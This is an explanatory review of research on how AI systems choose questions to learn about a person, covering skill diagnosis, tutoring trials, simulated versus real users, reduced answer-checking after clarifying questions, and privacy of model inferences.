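The juice problem from the beginning, 3.9 litres shared among 13 friends, needs both division and decimals. A low ability score doesn't show which of the two a student lacks. Cognitive diagnosis models therefore replace the score with a yes or no for each skill. In one such model, DINA, students who have all the necessary skills answer correctly unless they slip, and everyone else answers correctly only by guessing.

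Suppose the chance of a slip is 10%, the chance of a lucky guess is 20%, and a student is equally likely to have both skills, only division, only decimals or neither. A wrong answer to the juice problem lowers the probability of "both" from 25% to 4% and raises the other three to 32% each. If the student then solves a problem that needs only division, the probability of "only division" rises to 64%. A wrong answer to a problem that needs only decimals then raises it to 79%.

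Someone has to list the skills and decide which exercises need them, and each additional skill doubles the number of combinations of skills a student might have. One of the programming courses that Feng and colleagues studied has 18 skills, which makes 262,144 combinations.

Marking answers only as right or wrong also loses information. Of two students who fail a programming exercise, one may have made a small typing error while the other had no idea how to begin. CodeGENCAT therefore uses the programs students write. For each exercise, a language model predicts several programs that a student with the estimated skills might write, and one version of the method picks the exercise for which these programs differ most. At first the model often wrote equivalent programs for students of different skill levels, so the researchers added a second stage of training to reward programs suited to the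 student's level. On records from two courses, with 246 and 374 students, the method predicted students' other results better than established adaptive tests did, especially early in the test.

### Predicting answers instead of describing the student

Wang and colleagues' model predicts how a student will answer questions it hasn't asked yet, and it chooses questions that make those predictions more certain. It does this without describing the student by an ability score or a list of skills.

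The researchers turned each past student's recorded questions and answers into one long text and trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict every answer from the questions and answers before it. The model can learn that students who miss one decimals problem tend to miss another, without anyone labelling either as a decimals problem. The researchers shuffled the order of each student's answers, assuming that the order doesn't matter.

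For a new student, the tester first decides which answers to predict. Call these target answers Z. For each candidate question x, the model estimates the probability of every possible answer y, adds each one to the history h in turn, and calculates how uncertain it would then be about Z:

EIG(x) = H(Z | h) − Σ p(y | h, x) · H(Z | h, x, y)

This is the usual expected information gain, with unseen answers in place of θ. Suppose Z is whether a student will solve a certain decimals problem, and the model puts the probability at 50%. The candidate question is another decimals problem, which the student is also 50% likely to solve. If a correct answer would raise the probability for Z to 80% and a wrong one would lower it to 20%, the entropy of Z falls from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of 0.28 bits.

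### Uncertainty that questions can't remove

Suppose two students each have a 50% chance of solving the next decimals problem. The first is new, and past students have nearly always solved either all such problems or none. The second has already tried 40 of them and solved 20, with no pattern. One answer from the first student almost settles how they will do on similar problems, while another answer from the second changes the prediction very little. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data can remove and "aleatoric" for the noise that remains.

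Although the model predicts a 50% chance of a right answer for both of these students, it can tell them apart by simulating a series of answers. It predicts an answer, adds it to the history as if the student had given it, and predicts the next one. For the first student, each simulated series is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the second, each series stays a mix of right and wrong answers. If a tester could observe endless answers from a student, the only uncertainty left would be the noise in those answers, so Wang and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about answers that are still missing.

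The simulation works only if the model doesn't learn from answers it has made up. Falck and colleagues found that general-purpose models seemed to learn from such answers over long sequences. Training on shuffled records of real people may reduce the problem, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it does when they measured the accuracy and calibration of the predictions.

### Tests on students, voters and objects

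The experiments used three sets of recorded answers. The first contains students' answers to 938 multiple-choice questions on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The second contains Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions on political issues. The third comes from a version of 20 Questions that the researchers built, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,200 questions about each of 800 objects.

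In each of 10,000 trials, the program picked 20 candidate questions, 5 target questions and a person or object that was not in the training data. It asked candidate questions one at a time, looked up the recorded answers and then predicted the answers to the target questions. The table shows the share of target answers predicted correctly after four candidate questions.

| Method | Mathematics | Political opinions |
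|---|---|---|
| Llama without this training, random questions | 60.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama trained to learn from examples, questions similar to the targets | 62.8% | 50.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 67.8% | 59.9% |

In 20 Questions, the method reached 73.8%. It reached 61.3% with a smaller Llama model and 52.0% with the much older GPT-2.

The methods in the table differ in both their training and how they choose questions, so the researchers also compared choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random, separately for each model. In 20 Questions, using information gain helped their trained model but made almost no difference to the second model in the table. It made the untrained model worse, by almost 15% on the hardest targets, because poor predictions lead to poor questions.

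The trained model was also well calibrated, which means predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Its confidence and accuracy both rose as it asked more questions, so a tester could use the stated confidence to decide when to stop asking questions.

Adaptive questioning helped most with uncommon answers. In mathematics and 20 Questions, the percentage gain over random questions was more than ten times as large on targets where fewer than 30% of people gave the same answer as this person as it was on all targets. In the opinion survey, it was five times as large. This makes sense because a model can predict a typical student's answers from what most students do, but it has to ask the right question to discover that a student struggles with a topic most people find easy. The ratios may exaggerate the benefit, though, because the same improvement is a larger percentage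 when the starting accuracy is low. Looking several questions ahead worked better than greedy selection for all kinds of target.

Nobody took these adaptive tests live, so the results depend on the assumption that people would have given the same answers if the program had chosen the order of the questions.

### Finding the misconception behind a mistake

A tutor also needs to know why an answer is wrong. A student who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.4 may believe that the number with more digits is always larger. A misconception like this causes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, unlike a careless slip.

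A multiple-choice test can reveal misconceptions if each wrong option matches one. In a conversation, the tutor has to infer the misconception from the student's own words. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a hypothesis about the student's error, then searches a list of known misconceptions for similar ones and ranks the results. According to its review of earlier research, language models diagnose misconceptions less well than methods that represent misconceptions explicitly.

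*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo et al., 2026) tested five small models on spotting an error and naming the misconception behind it. Mistral 7B was the best at spotting errors when the data also included correct answers, but the worst at naming which of 55 misconceptions was behind an error. Its accuracy at naming misconceptions was at most 25.5%, compared with 54.5% for the best model, Qwen3.5 9B. The hypothesis-and-search method raised Mistral's accuracy on this task from 7.7% to 25.5%, but Qwen did slightly better without it.

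Reading more of the conversation made the models worse at spotting errors in this mixed data. They called 80% of answers wrong, up from 56%, and recognised fewer of the correct ones. A tutor with this bias would keep questioning students who had already understood.

The researchers then checked whether a correct diagnosis improved the tutoring. GPT-5-mini played students with a given misconception, and after five turns of tutoring each student tried a new problem. The students succeeded 76.6% of the time when the tutor received the right diagnosis, 80.8% when it received a deliberately wrong one and 78.5% when it received none. These differences were not statistically significant. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have recovered with almost any help.

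The scoring rule had a much larger effect. On one set of conversations, the success rate was 42.1% when the student's final reply had to match the expected answer exactly and 81.3% when a language model judged whether the student had understood. Human ratings of 200 conversations agreed far better with the language model judges than with exact matching.

Few studies follow the process from diagnosis to learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only 20 explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of these used the estimate to choose what to do next. Ten measured learning in people, and just one of them tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material.

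### Tutors with real students

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform gave either a written hint or a text chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A person checked every message LearnLM wrote. The table shows the share of pupils who succeeded afterwards.

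| Support | Same question, second try | Any remaining question on the topic | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervision | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero. The supervisors sent about three quarters of its messages with at most two characters changed. The platform had already inferred the misconception from the student's wrong answer and included it in the prompt, so LearnLM didn't have to find it. The trial supports this way of teaching once the tutor has a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a model can make the diagnosis through conversation.

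In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested a tutor that had to work out the student's error on its own. They recruited 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for the sides of a fenced field and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, participants received the correct answer, a general explanation, a general explanation with an account of their own error, or a chat with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked guiding questions.

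The chats led participants to the right equation after 64% of their errors. On harder versions of the practice problems, the chat group scored 9 percentage points higher than the groups that read explanations, a barely statistically significant difference. It did no better on two other problems that went beyond what participants had practised. The chat group also practised for 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others, so extra practice problems might have helped as much. Participants who were told exactly what was wrong with their equation did not do detectably better than those who read the general explanation.

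Students who can choose whether to talk to a tutor may give it little evidence of what they know. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

### Questions that teach and questions that measure

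One of Asher and colleagues' conversations shows how a tutor's questions can do both. The problem was to fence a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate in one of the sides of length x. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The participant may have forgotten that a rectangle has two sides of length x, or thought the gate replaced a whole side.

The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate. The participant correctly gave 2x + 2y, which made the first explanation unlikely. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the amount of fencing, and the participant explained that one x was no longer needed. This confirmed the second explanation. Finally, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

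The last question contained most of the correction, so answering it correctly is weak evidence of understanding. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of understanding a topic, and students who understand it answer correctly 90% of the time. Without a hint, students who don't understand it answer correctly 20% of the time, so a correct answer raises the probability of understanding to 82%. If a hint lets 60% of the students who don't understand answer correctly, a correct answer raises it only to 60%. The hint reduces the expected information gain from 0.40 bits to 0.09, but the student may need it to learn.

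A good test question and a good teaching question can also differ in difficulty. An adaptive test is designed to choose exercises that the student has about an even chance of failing, and it usually gives no help. A tutor may break a problem into steps the student can probably manage, even though the student's answers are then easy to predict.

Tutoring also breaks an assumption behind both adaptive testing and the method of Wang and colleagues, which is that the student's knowledge stays the same throughout. Bayesian knowledge tracing relaxes this assumption. After updating the probability that a student has mastered a skill, it adds the chance that the student has just learned it:

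new probability = m + (1 − m) · t

where m is the probability after the answer and t is the chance of learning the skill from one exercise. If m is 60% and t is 20%, the new probability is 68%. The order of the answers now matters, because a recent success is better evidence of what the student knows than an early failure.

More questions can also make students impatient. In the LearnLM trial, 44% of the supervisors' edits adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right. The explanations would have helped the tutor tell understanding from a lucky guess, but the pupils wanted to move on. A tutor can instead check understanding later by giving a new problem without hints, as the trial did on the next topic.

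### Students unlike those in the data

All the testing methods here need answers from earlier students. An adaptive test uses them to estimate how difficult its exercises are, and Wang and colleagues' model uses them to learn which answers tend to occur together. A school with a new course and no records can't train such a model. The model reads the text of each question, so it might handle new ones, but the experiments tested it on new people without setting aside new questions.

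The test students also came from the same pool as the training students, so the method's success with uncommon answers shows that it can recognise patterns that are rare in that pool, but not that it can recognise patterns missing from it. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the quality of the model's predictions, but the limit gets weaker as the predicted answers differ more from the real ones.

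A pupil who has recently moved to the country may be good at mathematics but slow at reading the language. If the model learned from students who all read fluently, it will probably treat the pupil's mistakes on word problems as a sign of weak mathematics and may give more word problems. Test developers look for exercises that students from one group fail more often than equally able students from another, but this requires enough answers from both groups.

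Good average calibration can hide such a failure. Suppose predictions made with 80% confidence are right 81% of the time for 95% of students, but only 60% of the time for the other 5%. The overall rate is 79.95%, almost exactly the stated 80%. A school would notice the problem only by checking the predictions for the smaller group separately.

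## What changes when a real person is answering?

In most experiments so far, a language model has played the answerer, usually under strict rules. The benchmark *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), for example, requires its simulated user to treat the same question the same way every time, reveal only facts that exactly match the question, and never volunteer anything. Such rules keep a test fair because the questioner gets credit only for facts it asked for. Pranav M R and colleagues had a model check 1,334 answers from their simulated user and found that the simulated user had volunteered only 1% to 3% of the details it gave.

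Real people get tired, skip questions, answer vaguely, change their minds, react to how a question is worded, and mention things nobody asked about. A user asked "Is the dinner for a birthday?" might reply "yes and grandpa can't hear a thing, also is there parking", or give up and phone a restaurant.

### How people's answers differ

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. The people and the simulated users played customers in the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The table compares the people with one of the simulated users, GPT-4o. The percentages are approximate because the researchers identified most of the features in the table with word lists and text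 patterns.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In *TRACER* (2026), a study of customer-service conversations, simulated customers often gave a full name, an email address and an order number at once, while a real person might write only that she needs help with a return. For two families of models, giving too much information at once was a reason the simulated customers were judged non-human in 78% to 87% of cases.

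People also repeat themselves. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), they restated 39% of the parts of their goal on average, and a third of their messages only repeated earlier information. A program that treats every reply as independent evidence would count the same fact twice and become too confident.

A questioner that states an assumption relies on the user to correct it if it is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had models write the user's next message. One GPT-based simulator pushed back after 21% of challenges when the assistant was right and 49% when it was wrong. Real users pushed back after 19% and 24%, respectively. Testing an assistant with this simulator would therefore overstate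 how often users correct its mistakes. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted more like real users to being challenged or endorsed, so each simulator needs to be checked separately.

Some people put in very little effort. For *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) recruited 76 people to edit ten summaries for a given audience. Twelve didn't finish, 18 finished too quickly to have read everything, and another 16 left even the first summary unchanged. The researchers excluded these 46 people, and some of the remaining 30 still showed signs of fatigue.

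Researchers have begun to build such habits into simulators. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying software requirements, includes a "Vague Requester" and a "Mind Changer". Some preferences are stable, though. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 people from 52 countries their own statements from two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

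### Do simulated users give the right test results?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It completed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, apparently because those models had trouble following the task instructions.

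A simulator can also be right on average and wrong about particular tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks, spread evenly over six difficulty levels, so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With human participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with these participants 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator was 60%. The difficulty levels were based on only five simulated attempts per task, so chance may explain part of the difference on the tasks it had always failed.

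The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The simulator's average of 50% was about right for Standard American English speakers but too high for AAVE speakers. On the full set of shop tasks, the agent's success rate also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed.

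Simulated users are even weaker evidence of whether a method can learn an individual's preferences. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it talk to four chatbots and rank them, as the participant had done. GPT-4o reproduced the chatbots' overall order across all participants, but it picked a person's favourite chatbot for a particular conversation topic only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A simulation might therefore show which questioning method works better on average, but not whether the method has learned what a particular person likes.

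GPT-4o ranked the first chatbot in its prompt best in 44.9% of cases and the last one best in 7.2%, while people showed only a slight preference for one position. A simulated user that answers multiple-choice questions could have a similar bias, so experimenters should shuffle the options.

Some results favour simulators. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of their judgements, which is not reliably different from guessing. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluation. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many. For instance, a thousand simulated customers may each be believable even if all of them are patient and polite,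 which a thousand real customers would not be.

### Training with simulated users

A model can learn habits that suit only the simulated user it trains with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulator they practised with. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages from real chatbot users. The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants' replies during writing tasks.

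The assistant that practised with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, so the training had no detectable benefit. The one that practised with a simulator trained on real messages won 58.1%. In automated tests, using a larger simulator helped significantly only if it was trained on real messages. The choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

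Role-playing can still be useful for training. CollabLLM and the image assistant built by Pranav M R and colleagues both learned from simulated users and then did better with real ones. But higher scores with a simulator don't guarantee better results with real users.

Gröner and Chiou tested an assistant that tried to learn a user's writing style from edits. It improved after a single example from a simulated editor, but the researchers found no reliable benefit with people. One version did improve with people, but the participants using it had mostly just deleted sentences, and its slow loading may have driven away more committed people. GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its style easier to learn. The human study was small and excluded many participants, so it is better evidence that simulated and human edits differ than of how well the method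 works.

### People check less after answering questions

Even a simulator that answers exactly like a person wouldn't show how questions affect what the person does next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Each participant made three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, a smart lock or a car; planning a trip to New York; finding an apartment; or arranging a group dinner. Half received the assistant's answer immediately, and the others first answered two clarifying questions.

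Every decision had three parts, each with a stated requirement and an open preference. In the smart lock task, for example, one part required installation within a week, and participants could choose to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. The researchers assembled its answers from prepared paragraphs, so both groups read answers of about the same length.

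Each participant saw three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. A wrong answer might fit a participant's wish to install the lock but recommend one that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the error by comparing the answer with the requirements on the screen. They then accepted the answer unchanged or selected the parts they wanted to change.

| | No questions | Two questions |
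|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the answer (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

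All these differences are statistically significant, though several only just. The effects are small to moderate. Reading time differed by 0.54 standard deviations, and overall acceptance rose from 46% to 60%, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. People who had answered questions also read correct answers faster, so missed errors don't fully explain the difference in reading time.

The questions reduced requests for changes based on personal preference from 19% of answers to 11%. Like the participants in the GATE study, most people found the questions easy to answer. But acceptance rose about as much for wrong answers as for correct ones, so people became more willing to accept an answer without becoming better at telling whether it was right.

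Suppose an assistant breaks a stated requirement in 10 of every 100 answers. At the study's acceptance rates, users would accept about four of these wrong answers if the assistant asked no questions first, and about five if it asked some. The questions would have to reduce the wrong answers from 10 to 7.5 to keep the number of accepted errors the same. Asking about preferences may do little to prevent this kind of error, because the user has already stated the requirement.

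### Errors near the topics of the questions

Most of the increase in accepted errors was in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. If it had asked who would install the lock, participants were more likely to miss a problem with the installation date than one with the neighbour's access.

| | No questions | Error in a part not asked about | Error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
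| Whole answer accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Wrong paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Participant named the error | 38% | 37% | 23% |

When the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, people who had answered questions did about as well as those who hadn't. Across both kinds of error, people who had answered questions named 30% and the others named 38%, but this difference was not significant. The effect on acceptance is therefore clearer than the effect on noticing errors. Some participants later said they had noticed an error in a paragraph they had left unchanged.

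General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in how people checked the answers.

### Was it the questions or the better-fitting answer?

The two groups differed in more than whether the assistant asked questions. When it asked, it used the replies, so two of its three paragraphs matched the participant's choices; otherwise, it picked the preferences at random. Zheng and colleagues designed the study this way because assistants normally ask questions to use the answers.

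This leaves at least two explanations for the result. A person who has discussed the installation may feel that it is settled and doesn't need checking. Or a paragraph that matches what the person wants may seem right, whether or not the assistant asked a question first. Either would lead people to do less checking of the parts the assistant asked about. They may also have read the answer faster because they had already thought about the options.

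Zheng and colleagues suspect that both the conversation and the better fit contributed. The fit of individual paragraphs may not fully explain why people who answered questions felt less need to check the whole plan and had fewer criteria to keep track of. A follow-up study could separate the effects by adding one group that answers the questions but receives randomly chosen options, and another that skips the questions and receives options that fit preferences recorded in an earlier session.

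The experiment measures the combined effect of asking questions and using the replies, as real assistants do, so it doesn't show that questions alone make people less careful. An assistant that personalised its answers using a person's chat history, without asking questions, might have the same effect.

The participants also didn't have to live with their decisions, and they may check more carefully when spending their own money. Two thirds of the answers were wrong, which is probably more than most users would expect. The result also may not extend to factual errors. Zheng and colleagues left these out because only one of 21 people in a pilot study had identified one.

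### Personal facts and what a model infers from them

Questions also collect personal information. In the dinner example, the user reveals that their grandfather has trouble hearing, a health fact about someone who isn't in the conversation. Asking whether the user wanted a quiet or a lively place would have settled the choice without revealing this. In other cases, the more sensitive question may be the more informative one, so a designer who values privacy should weigh the loss of privacy against the information gained.

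A model can also infer facts that nobody told it. If somebody wants help with an email requesting sick leave, the model may infer things about their job, health and relationship with their manager. People prefer being asked to having their preferences inferred. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at an average of 74.2 out of 100 when it was based on what users explicitly say or rate, and 52.5 when it was inferred from information such as demographics or chat history.

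Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, interviewed 18 regular ChatGPT users about what a model could infer from their own conversations. A program analysed each person's chat history and showed them inferences about their identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Participants rated 215 inferences. They chose about half of these themselves, and the program picked the rest as especially sensitive.

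Participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 4.82 for the inferences that participants found least intrusive and least surprising, 3.17 for those they found intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. One participant had not expected the system to infer that she might be socially isolated.

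Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought that 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. One person, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember family matters. Other inferences were wrong because the system misidentified the user's reason for sharing something. It treated a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant, and a brainstorming session for a course as evidence of an interest in acting.

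Acceptance also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for the AI platform using it to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. People were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests.

These participants were mostly young, knew AI well and were willing to let a research program analyse their chats, so other people may be less comfortable. The researchers' program made the inferences, and ChatGPT's may differ. But the study shows that collecting less information isn't a complete solution, because a fact that a model needs for one task can support an unwanted conclusion later. Users also need control over what the model infers.

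### Designing and testing systems that ask questions

Simulated users are still useful for comparing many systems quickly. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people then repeat a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from every subject, to check whether the systems' ranking stays the same. Researchers should recruit people with different dialects and levels of experience, and build and test a simulator on separate human conversations. Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not make it more realistic overall. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

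Researchers also need to check that the simulator follows its own rules. *MultiVerse* (2026) cites an earlier study that found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the original τ-bench simulator. The rate was 16% in a new telecom task with tighter limits on the simulator's behaviour.

Tests with people should continue until the person has decided what to do with the answer. In the symptom-checking trial, many people didn't adopt a relevant condition the model had named, and in *Is That Clear?* many accepted a wrong answer while feeling more satisfied. Researchers can plant errors in the model's answers, including in the parts it asked about, and count how many people accept them.

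Users check an answer least in the parts the assistant asked about, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant check its answer against every stated requirement, especially in those parts. It could also show which requirements it has checked and which assumptions remain, but merely marking a topic as "covered" might make people check even less. They also suggest asking the user to compare an important part of the answer with the requirements. They haven't tested these measures.

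To protect privacy, the assistant should ask about the choice it has to make before asking for personal reasons behind it. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of sensitive ones and let temporary ones expire. They also wanted the assistant to ask permission before sharing an inference with another company. Users need to see the messages behind each inference to make these decisions.
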